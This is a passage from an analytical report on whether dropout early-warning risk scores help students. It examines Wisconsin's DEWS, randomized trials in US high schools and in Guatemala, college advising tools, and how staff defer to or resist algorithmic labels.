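DEWS also showed staff the scores themselves. A counselor who started with the lowest score and worked upward would have treated students who scored 75 and 76 almost the same. If most counselors worked this way, DEWS could have helped many students without causing any jump at the cutoff.

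Comparing students just below and just above the cutoff can also overstate the benefit of flagging. If a school has a fixed number of mentoring places, giving one to a high-risk student may take it from a moderate-risk student. Suppose this raises the graduation rate by 2.4 percentage points among students just below the cutoff and lowers it by 2.4 points among those just above. The comparison would show an effect of 4.8 points, although no more students would graduate overall.

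The researchers tried to exclude districts that ignored DEWS by keeping only those that logged in every year on record. But the login records begin in 2018, when these students were already in high school, so some of the remaining districts may never have looked at the students' eighth-grade scores.

Perdomo and colleagues ran a second test that did not depend on the cutoff. They trained one model to predict graduation from all the student data available to DEWS, and another from the same data plus the DEWS score and label. If the predictions had changed how schools treated students, including them might have improved the forecast. The two models performed almost identically, with AUCs of 0.862 and 0.863. This is weak evidence that the predictions had no effect, because DEWS calculated its score from the same data, so the score added new information only to the extent that the formula changed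 from year to year.

### Why the press reported no effect

In April 2023 The Markup reported, based on early findings the researchers had shared, that DEWS "has had no effect" on graduation among students it labeled high risk. The abstract of that month's draft by Perdomo and colleagues also sounded fairly definite: "we find no evidence that it has led to improved graduation rates." But finding no evidence of an effect doesn't show that there is none, especially in a study that could easily miss an effect of 5 points.

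The researchers revised the paper in September 2023. Later that month, García Mathewson reported more precisely that they couldn't rule out an increase of zero. In the final version, published in June 2025, Perdomo and colleagues write that DEWS "may have caused a single-digit percentage increase in graduation rates," but that they can't reliably rule out that it had no benefit. Critics who cite the study as proof that the labels failed are relying on wording that the researchers dropped. Defenders overstate the evidence for a benefit when they cite the 4.8 points without the interval.

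### Trials in American high schools

Randomized trials avoid most of the problems with the cutoff comparison, but the American ones tested much more than the effect of labeling students. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, tested EWIMS, the seven-step team procedure described in AIR's guides. They randomly assigned 37 high schools in three Midwestern states to start using it in 2014–15 and 36 others to carry on as usual for a year. The schools had 37,671 first- and second-year students.

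| After one year | EWIMS schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Chronically absent | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Low grade average (2.0 or below) | 17% | 19% |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the differences in absence and course failure were statistically significant. In an additional analysis, average grades were slightly higher in the EWIMS schools (2.98 against 2.87). The improvements in absence and course failure are encouraging because both are good predictors of graduation. But the trial did not measure graduation, and the share of students with too few credits was the same in both groups.

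It is hard to explain why fewer students were absent or failed courses, because nearly all the schools carried out little of the procedure. Faria and colleagues also found that EWIMS schools didn't review data more often or offer more or different kinds of help. They were more likely to have a team responsible for at-risk students, so the same help may have reached students who needed it more, or staff may have paid closer attention to absences. The trial can't show which of these happened.

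The title of AIR's announcement, *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students on Path to Graduation*, is stronger than the results for course credits justify. In it, Jessica Heppen, who led the study, said that schools "still achieved better results for students" despite limited implementation. The table shows better results for two of the five outcomes.

A second trial paid for more staff time. Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention*, studied attendance and course passing among ninth graders in 41 high schools. Each treated school got a half-time facilitator with a background in education or social work, who brought data on absences, behavior and failed courses to a school team and helped it plan a response. According to the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the federal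 education research agency, this support cost about $44,000 per school per year. The comparison schools got $5,000 a year for taking part.

The trial found no statistically significant improvement in attendance or course passing. This weakens the argument that early warning only needs proper staffing, although with 41 schools the trial could have missed a modest gain. Both this trial and the EWIMS trial tested simple indicators combined with training and a team, not a machine-learned score, so they can't show whether DEWS-style predictions would have done better or worse.

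### A list of names in Guatemala

A trial in Guatemala did test the predictions separately from the rest of the program. Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, studied students moving from sixth to seventh grade, when about a third leave school. They randomly divided 4,000 public primary schools into four groups of 1,000. One group got nothing. The other three got a half-day training session and a short guide on keeping students in school, with advice such as explaining how much more people earn with further schooling and helping families fill in scholarship forms. Two of those three also got a list of the students at highest predicted risk, and one of those two got monthly reminders as well.

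| What schools received | Fall in dropout (points) | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.5 | 3.2 | −0.3 (a slight rise) |
| Training and list | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Training, list and reminders | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Overall, the program reduced dropout by 1.3 percentage points, but surprisingly, the list added nothing detectable to the average effect. Schools seemed to need the list, since the model behind it identified 82% of the students who would drop out, whereas the schools' own official risk flags had identified fewer than 5%. Paperwork may explain part of that gap, because every flag a school submitted created more work for its staff.

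A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the list itself changed the dropout rate by between -0.6 and +1.4 points. This null result is much more informative than Wisconsin's, but it probably understates what a list can do, because only about two-thirds of the schools that should have received a list reported getting one. Training made up about 92% of the program's cost, so even a small benefit from the list could have justified the money spent on it.

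The list may have changed which students benefited. Before the program, principals and teachers marked boys as at risk about 50% more often than girls, although boys were 13% less likely to drop out. Training alone benefited only boys, but when the list was added, boys and girls gained equally. Haimovich and colleagues consider this suggestive evidence that the list corrected a biased belief. If they are right, a prediction can make help fairer without increasing the total benefit, and a study that measured only average effects would miss the change. But they also split the results by risk and school size, and a pattern found in one of several subgroup comparisons needs confirmation.

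The overall result also has weaknesses. The treated schools happened to start with higher dropout, so the researchers compared changes from the previous year. Without further adjustment for differences between students and between schools, that comparison gives a similar estimate, 1.0 point, but it is so uncertain that it could be chance. About a third of the schools that were supposed to get nothing reported receiving the guide, which would make the program look less effective than it was. Allowing for this and for schools that did not take part, the researchers estimate a reduction of 3.1 points in schools that participated because of the program. The public registration, *Early Warning Systems for dropout prevention* (Adelman, Haimovich and Vazquez, 2019), lists the same four groups but is dated April 2019, almost a year after the training. It therefore protects less against choosing an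 analysis after seeing the data than an earlier registration would have.

Still, the program cost less than $3 per student, so even a small effect was worthwhile. The World Bank's *Guatemala* (2025), a brief on the trial, states that early-warning systems "have shown results" in richer countries. The American trials support that claim only for some short-term outcomes.

### What colleges have learned

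The Dutch field experiment by Plak and colleagues (2022) is the closest college equivalent of the Guatemalan list. It used random assignment to test whether giving risk predictions to a university's existing student counselors would help first-year students. The predictions did not reduce dropout or improve academic performance. A lack of counselors can't easily explain this result, though the counselors may have lacked an effective form of help to offer.

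An American trial, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), tested more intensive advising with about 10,000 low-income and first-generation students at eleven public universities. The universities randomly assigned students to their usual advising or to extra advising in which staff used data to spot problems and contact students early. Across the eleven universities, the early results showed no significant gain in credits, grades or persistence. Students at Georgia State University, which led the project, did benefit. One good result among eleven could be luck, but Georgia State also had long experience with this kind of advising. Because the trial tested the extra help and the data together, it can't show what the predictions contributed at any of the universities.

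Purdue University's Course Signals once seemed to have much better results. The software showed students a colored signal for each course. *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) explains that green meant a high chance of success, based on the student's background and use of the university's online learning system. It also lists reported benefits such as more visits to subject help desks and better attendance at extra tutorials. Purdue's best-known claim was that students who took at least two courses with Signals were much more likely to stay at the university.

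In 2013 Mike Caulfield and Alfred Essa pointed out that staying in college could lead students to take more Signals courses, rather than the reverse, because students who stay longer have more time to take them. For example, suppose 1,000 students start college, 200 leave after one semester, and Signals has no effect on anyone. Each semester, every enrolled student has a 50% chance of taking one Signals course. Of the 800 who stay for the second semester, 200 take two Signals courses and 600 take one or none. The retention rate is then 100% for the 200 students who took two Signals courses and 75% for the other 800, so Signals would appear to raise retention by 25 percentage points.

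A fair comparison would group students by the Signals courses they took in their first semester, before anyone had left, and account for which students chose those courses. The flaw removes the main evidence that Signals kept students enrolled, though it doesn't prove that Signals was useless. Any school could make the same mistake by comparing students who received several meetings or mentoring sessions with students who received few, because students have to stay enrolled to attend them.

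### What a null result leaves open

A null result is one that finds no clear effect. In Wisconsin, a true effect of zero could have come about in very different ways. The effect of a label has two parts:

effect of the label = (extra share of students who get help × benefit of the help) + direct effect of the label

The direct effect covers anything the label does apart from bringing help, such as discouraging the student or lowering a teacher's expectations. These three invented schools all end up with the same total:

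| | Extra share who get help | Benefit of the help (points) | Direct effect (points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore the label | 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff act, but the help doesn't work | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The help works, but the label discourages students | 30% | 10 | −3 | 0 |

The three schools need different remedies. The first should get staff to use the labels, and the second should find better help. The third should keep the help but stop showing the label to teachers and students. The state can't determine from graduation data alone which of these problems a school has.

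Wisconsin did not collect the information needed to tell whether flagged students do better. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on DEWS scores and did not systematically record what help students then received.

The Guatemalan and Dutch results are harder to dismiss, because schools or counselors in those trials could already offer help, and the trials added predictions. They make it less likely that better predictions alone will produce large gains, but they don't show that the help itself was useless. A trial planned in Guatemala, described in *Guatemalan Unified Assistance and Resources for Development, Inspiration and Academic Navigation* (Coccia, 2026), would compare a school mentoring and information program with information alone. It doesn't involve a risk score, but it could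 show how much the mentoring adds.

### Wisconsin's record graduation rate

In 2024–25, 92% of Wisconsin students graduated on time, the highest rate since the state adopted its current measure in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. That rate alone is not enough to conclude that schools did fine without DEWS, which the state had paused in October 2023.

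But most of these students were in eighth grade in 2020–21 and ninth grade in 2021–22, when DEWS was still running. The pause came in their junior year, after the grades in which the system made predictions. Neither the pause nor DEWS can justifiably be credited with the record, because the rate had already reached a record the year before and many other things affect it, including attendance, grading standards and the recovery from the pandemic.

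The first students to start high school after the pause entered in fall 2024 and are due to graduate in 2028. Even their graduation rate will reveal little about whether the high-risk label helped. If the label raised the graduation rate of the students who got it by 4.8 percentage points, and about 11% of students got it, ending it would lower the state's rate by only about half a point, which ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide.

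### A trial that could settle it

An experiment that gave risk scores to some schools and not others, then compared graduation rates, would need an impractical number of schools because the likely effect is so small. In a school with 200 ninth graders and 20 mentoring places, the scores might help staff choose students who benefit more from mentoring. If that raised the average improvement in a mentored student's chance of graduating from 8 percentage points to 10, the school would gain 0.4 graduates, and its graduation rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points.

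Assigning the help itself by lottery would be far more efficient. Each school would make the three lists proposed earlier, with 20 names each from the counselor, the risk score and a simple rule. It would then hold a lottery for mentoring among everyone on any list. Comparing winners with losers would show how much mentoring helps the students each method picks, including those picked only by the score.

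If about 60% of those score-only students would graduate without mentoring, the trial would need roughly 700 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point benefit. At eight per school, it would need about 90 schools, not many more than the 73 in the EWIMS trial.

To measure the effect of the label, researchers would show the scores and labels to staff in a randomly chosen half of the schools and hide them in the other half. They would record all the help each student received, including ordinary help from teachers and counselors. They would then compare students who lost the lottery for mentoring places across the two sets of schools. If those whose labels were visible to staff received no more ordinary help and did worse, the label itself would be the likely cause.

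The trial should also test whether prediction is the best use of the money. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) argues that judging Wisconsin's system requires comparing it with existing ways of finding students and with investments such as teacher training or better facilities. Another 30 schools could receive the same money without a list of flagged students and spend it on whatever they thought would help most.

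The half-time facilitator in the 41-school trial cost $44,000 per school. At that rate, a year of support for all 120 schools would cost about $5.3 million. IES's *Getting Students to the Finish Line* (2012) records a federal grant of $3.46 million for the earlier trial, so the new trial would be expensive but not out of proportion to what the government has already spent on the question.

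## How staff respond to risk labels

School staff who see a high-risk label may defer to it, ignore it, or follow it mainly when it fits what they already believe.

A hypothetical district calculates risk scores for its ninth graders and randomly chooses which high-risk labels its counselors see. The table shows the share of high-risk students whom the counselors call in for a meeting. The figures are invented and cover only students about whom the counselors have no strong opinion.

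| | Label hidden | Shown, staff defer | Shown, staff ignore it | Shown, staff follow selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students from poor families | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Students from better-off families | 20% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Both groups (equal in size) | 20% | 80% | 20% | 55% |

These counselors trust the labels about poor students and largely disregard them for everyone else. A researcher who saw only the bottom row could mistake the rise from 20% to 55% for moderate trust in all the labels.

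To tell the three descriptions apart, a researcher has to know what staff would have done without the labels and look at groups of students separately. Counting how often staff agree with the labels is not enough, because counselors already watch absences and failed courses, which also affect the scores. Their judgments would often match the labels even if they never opened the software.

Following a label that fits one's own opinion can also be sensible. As calculated earlier, a high-risk label from DEWS raises the odds that a student will not graduate on time about sixfold. Suppose a counselor thinks one student has a 10% chance of not graduating on time and another has a 2% chance. If she based these estimates on information the model doesn't use, the label should raise the first to 40% and the second to only 11%. If she meets with every student whose risk is above 25%, she would be right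 to act on the first label and set the second aside.

A counselor's prior opinion of a student becomes a problem when it rests on something the risk score already includes. DEWS used family income and race, so a counselor who finds a high-risk label more believable because the student is poor counts poverty twice.

### What Wisconsin schools did with the labels

About two-thirds of Wisconsin districts logged in to DEWS at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, but only 38% of the 80 districts that answered a survey by The Markup said they used it.

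Chance can't explain a gap this large. If the 80 districts were a random sample of the roughly 420 in the state, the survey's margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. But districts chose whether to answer. If two-thirds of all districts used DEWS, nearly three-quarters of those that didn't answer must have used it. That is possible, because districts that relied on the labels may have been reluctant to discuss them with a reporter. The survey also came later than the login records, and a central-office administrator may not know what a counselor downloads.

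The most likely explanation is that some districts logged in without making real use of the system. Someone can open a dashboard once in September and never return. If 38% is right for the whole state and every user logged in, more than two in five of the districts that logged in did not consider themselves users. Two-thirds is then close to an upper limit on use, and the labels probably influenced decisions in well under two-thirds of districts.

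Perdomo and colleagues report that the districts with the greatest need logged in most, but the pattern is weak. The share of years in which a district logged in correlated at 0.20 with its population, −0.16 with its graduation rate and −0.01 with its median household income. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.) Graduation rates therefore account for less than 3% of the variation in logins between districts, and income for practically none.

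Staff in many districts didn't look at the risk labels, so the labels couldn't bias them. But some schools gave the labels weight. The Markup reported that a school in Kenosha drew up a list of 30 to 40 students for summer visits, based mostly on the DEWS label. Appleton used DEWS in decisions about caseloads, Winneconne used it for letters to parents, and Richland planned to use it for mentoring.

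These accounts show that staff relied on the labels. Such reliance is automation bias only when staff let a label override better information. In Kenosha, the obvious other source of information was the students' middle school teachers. It would have been automation bias if a teacher had explained that a student's absences came from a broken leg that had since healed, and the school had kept the student on the list anyway because of the label. If the school never asked the teachers, it missed useful information but didn't override any. It isn't clear from The Markup's account which happened.

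The consequences of a wrong label also differ between these uses. At the statewide rate, about 10 of 35 high-risk students would not graduate on time. Visits to the other 25 would take some staff time and might be awkward. A parent who reads the prediction in a letter may take it as the school's considered opinion. Caseload decisions mostly affect how staff divide their work, so a few wrong labels would tend to matter less. Richland's plan shows only what the district intended to do.

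The Kenosha list could also have led staff to overlook students who were at risk, which is a less visible error. A student with a low-risk label whom nobody at the new school had met would have had little chance of a visit. Yet more than a third of the Wisconsin students who did not graduate on time had low-risk labels.

Staff can also believe a label but not act on it. Feathers (2023), in *WI DPI and Midwest REL DEWS study*, quotes the finding about Wisconsin principals mentioned earlier, that the link between DEWS and help for students was weaker than it could be, "either conceptually or within the tool itself." A principal who believes a label but can't see what to do next will look in the data like one who ignored it. Having a mentor to assign might change what that principal does, but better evidence of the model's accuracy wouldn't.

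### Tutors who looked, and what they looked at

The most detailed records of how teaching staff use predictions come from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution with about 170,000 students. Its part-time tutors each support 15 to 20 students on a course. Every week, software called OU Analyse predicts whether each student will submit the next assignment and marks the student red, amber or green.

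Even volunteers used the dashboard sparingly at first. In 2015–16, 59 tutors on nine courses agreed to try it. Seven never opened it, and half opened it in 13% of the weeks or fewer, although the most frequent user opened it in 91%. *The scalable implementation of predictive learning analytics at a distance learning university* (2020) reports that the number of tutors who opened the system at least once rose from 52 in 2015–16 to 1,159 in 2018–19. Use still varied widely between tutors, from active to occasional.

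Students did not always do better when their tutors used the predictions more often. In *Empowering online teachers through predictive learning analytics*, Herodotou, Hlosta and colleagues (2019) studied 559 tutors, 189 of whom had access to the predictions, and more than 14,000 students on 15 courses. The students who benefited most had tutors who opened the system in 10–40% of the weeks and contacted the students it flagged. They did significantly better than the students those tutors had taught the year before without predictions.

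Comparing each tutor with their own previous year controls for lasting differences between tutors, but not for changes in a tutor's behaviour. A tutor who decides to pay closer attention to struggling students one year may open the dashboard more often and also phone more students, and the calls could account for the whole improvement. Tutors chose how much to use the system, so the study can't separate the value of the predictions from the effort of the tutors who used them.

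In an interview, one of six tutors from the 2015–16 group said the system's red flags mostly confirmed her suspicions, but that in two cases she had had no idea the student was in trouble. She also knew that false alarms often arose because students on her mathematics course could work offline, so the software might record little activity from someone who was studying hard. When she saw a flag, she looked into it herself.

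This tutor used the predictions much as defenders of early warning hope staff will. She acted on flags that surprised her and knew when to doubt them. But she worked under better conditions than a school counselor does. She had perhaps 20 students, the prediction concerned an assignment due within weeks, and she soon found out whether it was right. A sample of six self-selected tutors also can't establish how common her approach was.

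Olney, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Living in LA (P)LA Land?*, found less enthusiasm among 30 science and technology tutors whom the university had asked to use a similar dashboard in 2017–18. It showed the predictions beside each student's assignment marks and weekly clicks on the course website. The tutors used the predictions in five distinct ways, depending on their interpretation and the situation. They found the marks and clicks more useful than the predictions, and they did not think the dashboard had contributed much to how they supported students.

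These tutors set aside the model's conclusion and used some of the facts behind it, so none of the three descriptions quite fits them. Their choice is reasonable when they need to start a conversation. A tutor can ask a student why she stopped logging in three weeks ago, whereas a red light gives them nothing specific to discuss. But tutors who do this lose whatever the model adds by combining many facts.

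A teacher who knows that a student is at risk must also decide what to say. Olney and colleagues cite interviews with eight instructors who used Purdue's Signals software. The instructors generally found it useful for telling students where they stood early in the semester, but none felt confident about when to send positive and negative feedback, or in what proportion.

Some college advisers have refused to use predictions on principle. For *Advising the Whole Student* (2019), Kyle Jones interviewed professional advisers at a public American university that had adopted advising software with predictive features. They rejected the tools partly because the software was hard to use and partly because they felt morally uneasy. They also believed that relying on predictive measures violated a professional duty to understand each student as a whole person.

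An adviser with these objections would resist an accurate prediction as firmly as a wrong one, so better accuracy figures alone might not have changed the advisers' minds. Some researchers would call this resistance algorithm aversion, but the term fits only if the predictions deserved more weight than the advisers gave them, which the interviews don't test.

A college may still rely on predictions when individual staff refuse to use them. In *"This Is Not a Data Problem"*, an ethnographic study of data and algorithms at a public college in Ontario, Kelly McConvey and Shion Guha (2024) found that growing reliance on algorithms increased the surveillance of students, worsened existing inequities and automated part of the relationship between students and faculty. If a college automatically messages students with certain scores, it relies on those scores even if every adviser distrusts them.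 Research on one college can't show how common this is, but it suggests that studies of how counselors use scores could miss much of a college's reliance on them.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Observing staff at work rarely shows what they would have done without a prediction. Experiments can show this because the researcher controls what advice people receive. Few experiments involve student risk scores, so most of their results apply to schools only by analogy.

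In one of the closest studies, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, the first group should have followed the prediction more often. The researchers found no sign of this in the first experiment, with 605 people, or in the second, with 904.

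The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people in the Netherlands often stereotype negatively. This effect was about the same for algorithmic and human advice.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but this time it found no selective adherence either. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and civil servants may differ from the general public in other ways.

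The findings on automation bias come from comparing responses to an algorithm and a human expert, so they show only whether people trust the algorithm more. If participants gave both kinds of advice equally excessive weight, the comparison would show no difference, even though they were relying too much on the algorithm. School counselors could similarly accept a risk label as readily as a colleague's remark and check neither.

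*‘Just like I thought’* reports another Dutch experiment, in which police officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing. They, too, were more likely to trust and follow recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. This gives schools reason to doubt that a clearer screen would be enough to persuade a counselor to act on a surprising flag, the kind Knowles considers most valuable.

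Following only advice that agrees with one's own judgment may be sound, as the example of the 10% and 2% students showed. Whether the officers were biased depends on how good their intuitions were compared with the system's recommendations. Either way, people who accept only the advice they agree with will seldom change their decisions because of it.

Resistance to correct advice may be more common than acceptance of wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on a task with an AI decision aid. The study sorted responses into four types, which apply just as well to a counselor with a risk label:

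| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is incorrect | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The rate of automation bias was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among cadets. Algorithm aversion was significantly more common in both groups. Cadets' training and experience may have protected them against bad advice, but did not seem to make them more willing to take good advice.

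This analysis covered only easier rounds, in which people could confirm the right answer by looking, whereas school staff can't tell by looking at a ninth grader whether he will graduate. The four types also need care in a school, because even a well-calibrated label is usually "incorrect" for an individual student. About 70% of Wisconsin's high-risk students graduate on time. A counselor who meets with one of them hasn't shown automation bias, because a 30% risk of not graduating on time may well be worth a conversation.

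The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI favorably.

In a school, by contrast, the extra work often comes from accepting a high-risk label, which means a meeting, a call home and perhaps a written plan. Accepting a low-risk label takes no work. If effort affects counselors as it affected the annotators, they will tend to neglect high-risk labels and accept low-risk ones without checking them. The same counselor could then appear skeptical of the system when it flags a student and too trusting when it doesn't.

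This pattern would fit the low use in Wisconsin, and it would mean that automation bias in schools mainly harms students whom the system misses. The West Point experiment can't test the idea, because it measured only whether people followed incorrect advice, not whether they overlooked something the machine had failed to flag.

Experience and a stake in the task seem to reduce automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts doing realistic tasks.

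On this evidence, experiments with online volunteers probably exaggerate how readily a counselor would accept a wrong label. But most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict an outcome, and according to the survey, the difficulty of such tasks can increase the bias. Counselors' expertise may therefore reduce the bias, but having to predict an outcome four years ahead may increase it. Thirteen studies with such different tasks can't show which effect is larger.

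### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that staff can resist wrong scores in real decisions comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect need an investigation. The county gave them a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

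The workers changed their decisions when the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. If they had blindly deferred to the scores or ignored them, they would have responded the same way to right and wrong ones, so they must have been drawing on other information about the true risk.

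The Allegheny workers probably got some of their additional information from the call itself, since they heard the caller's allegations and the model did not use them. The result therefore supports giving labels to people who know the students. It offers less support for the way Wisconsin high schools mostly used DEWS, because counselors sorting new ninth graders may have had no additional information about them.

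The errors also differed in kind. A miscalculated score conflicts with existing facts, so a worker who knows those facts may notice the error. In most of Wisconsin's false alarms, the model calculated the score as intended from the student's records, and the student then graduated, as most students with such records do. Staff can't catch this kind of error by checking the inputs. They would need to know something the records leave out, such as that an older sister has moved back home and now gets the student to school.

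### Showing and hiding labels at random

Researchers do not appear to have run an experiment that randomly shows or hides individual students' risk labels and records what school staff then do. Such an experiment would be cheaper and quicker than the graduation trial proposed earlier, because observing which students staff decide to meet takes weeks, not years. Researchers could start with old student files before running the experiment in working schools.

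In the first stage, counselors would read anonymous files of past students from other districts and estimate each student's chance of graduating on time. The real DEWS label would then appear on a random half of the files, and the counselors could revise their estimates. The researchers would already know who graduated, and they wouldn't have to invent wrong labels because plenty of the real ones are wrong.

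The results would show whether counselors give the labels the right weight. For example, suppose counselors first gave some students an 80% chance of graduating, and 70% of those with a high-risk label graduated. The label then justifies lowering the estimate by 10 percentage points. Counselors who lower it by 30 points show automation bias, and those who lower it by 2 give the label too little weight. Counselors show selective adherence if they lower it by 30 points for poor students and 10 for others, even though the two groups graduated at the same rate.

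The files without labels are needed for comparison, since people often change an estimate on a second look even if they have learned nothing new. The labeled files should contain right and wrong labels in their usual proportions. If the researchers made half the low-risk labels wrong to get more examples, they would penalize counselors for trusting labels that are normally about 97% right.

However, revising a number on a form has no consequences for a counselor, and a file leaves out what she would learn by meeting the student. The second stage would therefore take place in schools. Counselors would first write down which ninth graders worried them. The state would then show them the risk labels for a random half of the students, and the school would record every meeting, call home, tutoring placement and course change during the semester.

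If counselors meet 40% of high-risk students when the label is hidden and 60% when it is visible, the study would need about 190 high-risk students to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Wisconsin's usual rates, nine schools with 200 ninth graders each would have that many. Detecting selective adherence would take a larger study. If the label raised the meeting rate by 30 percentage points for one group and 10 for another group of the same size, the study would need about 750 high-risk students, or roughly 35 schools. Both samples would probably need to be somewhat larger in practice, because students who share a counselor tend to get similar treatment.

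Staff at a few additional schools should see no labels. A counselor with fixed hours may make time for students with visible labels by dropping others, which would exaggerate the labels' effect when students are compared within a school. The schools without labels would show how many students she would otherwise have met.

The researchers should pay particular attention to students who worried the counselor at the start but had a low-risk label. If she meets with fewer of these students when she can see the label than when she can't, seeing it is leading her to set aside her concerns. Following these students to graduation would show how often she had been right to worry.

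## How human control weakens in school administration

A counselor who can set aside a risk label has formal control over what happens next. How much that control is worth depends largely on decisions that other people made before the label reached the counselor's screen:

- who set the threshold, and whether the school can change it
- what staff can see of how the score came about
- whether staff have the time and training to question it
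- whether anyone records what staff do with the labels
- whether staff hear about faults in the system
- whether the label has effects that no person has to approve

Human control can fail in one respect but not in others. Wisconsin gave its schools a lot of freedom but little information. Nevada's funding formula gives school staff no say in which students count as at-risk.

### Thresholds and hidden inputs in Wisconsin

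Wisconsin schools could replace the state's threshold of 0.785 with their own. To choose one sensibly, a school would need to know how many future graduates and non-graduates each threshold would flag. On its page for school staff, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction explained the default threshold and how it applied the margin of error, but it didn't give those figures. A school could have calculated them by matching old scores with graduation records. Most schools probably had nobody with time to do this and so kept the state's threshold.

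Staff also couldn't see how race, disability or family income had affected a student's score, because none of the four ratings on the student's profile covered personal characteristics. The Markup found that the department's Action Guide to using DEWS didn't mention that race, gender and eligibility for subsidized lunch were key inputs. A counselor relying on the guide could take a student's poverty into account without knowing that the score already reflected it.

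Listing a model's inputs is easy, but working out how much one of them contributed to a student's score is hard when the model combines many decision trees. In Cudahy, where Townsend and Newton went to school, district staff first told The Markup that they hadn't known about DEWS and that counselors were "excited about this resource." After reading the findings, the superintendent, Tina Owen-Moore, wrote, "That certainly changes my perspective!!" The findings included things the department had known for years, and learning them changed how she judged the tool, though her reaction doesn't prove that the labels were bad.

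### Training, time and money

Sara Croney, superintendent of the Maple School District, told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" Other principals and superintendents also said they had received little training in how DEWS generated its predictions.

According to Clune and Knowles, the department held training sessions around the state on interpreting and using DEWS, and it published advice on combining the scores with local data. Both accounts can be true, because voluntary sessions reach only the people who attend, and a counselor who went to one in 2014 may have left the school by 2023.

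The department also had early notice of the problem from the study of middle school principals mentioned earlier. It had worked on the study with the Regional Educational Laboratory Midwest, a federally funded research center. In July 2016 Clune and Knowles drew on the results when they wrote that the department clearly needed to provide more guidance, tools and training. The study remained unpublished until Feathers requested a copy in January 2023. The department's lawyer released it in full after asking the laboratory whether any restrictions applied.

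Staff would also have needed time to use any training they received. Clune and Knowles call the time of teachers and other staff the most critical resource for such a system, and they say schools must set some aside for staff to plan together. The state had no money to pay for that time. In its 2011 budget proposal, the department had asked for $20 million for its "Every Child a Graduate" program, which would have sent resources directly to struggling districts. Governor Scott Walker instead cut nearly $800 million from school funding over two years and did not fund the program. The department began piloting DEWS the next year.

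Divided among about 6,000 dropouts a year, $20 million over two years would have come to roughly $1,700 each, which might have paid for some tutoring or part of a mentor's salary. Schools instead got a list of names, and the people who received it had no extra time to check it.

### No record of what staff did

The department's login records showed which districts had opened DEWS, but not which labels staff acted on or rejected.

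In 2016, Clune and Knowles described a dashboard that would have filled much of this gap by letting schools add students to the state's at-risk list, remove them from it, and record the help each student received.

Records of this kind can be used to test whether staff judgment improves on the labels, which Wisconsin could not do during the decade it relied on human review. Suppose staff at several schools overrule 40 of 100 high-risk labels, and 70 of the 100 students later graduate on time. If 34 of those 40 students graduate (85%), compared with 36 of the other 60 (60%), staff probably used relevant information that the model lacked. If 70% of each group graduate, the staff's choices look no better than random. Successful help for the 60 would narrow the gap, so a small gap would be hard to interpret, but a large one would be good evidence that human review was working.

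### A fault the state did not report

The department told schools about some of the system's problems. On its page for staff, it explained that a new state exam had widened the margins of error in the preliminary scores for 2016–17, so more students received a moderate-risk label. It also explained how it had compensated for the missing 2020 tests.

Feathers reported in his 2023 investigation that the department had not told the schools using DEWS about its 2021 analysis of false alarms by race, and that it did not appear to have changed the model in the nearly two years since.

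A warning would have mattered most to a school about to attach a burden to the label, since the school would have learned which groups of students were most likely to bear it by mistake. Counselors still would not have known which individual labels were wrong. A badly written warning could also have done harm. A counselor who heard only that many labels on Black students were false alarms might have offered those students less help, even though DEWS scores understated the risk for students of color relative to White students. The department would have had to explain both findings together, which is difficult but possible.

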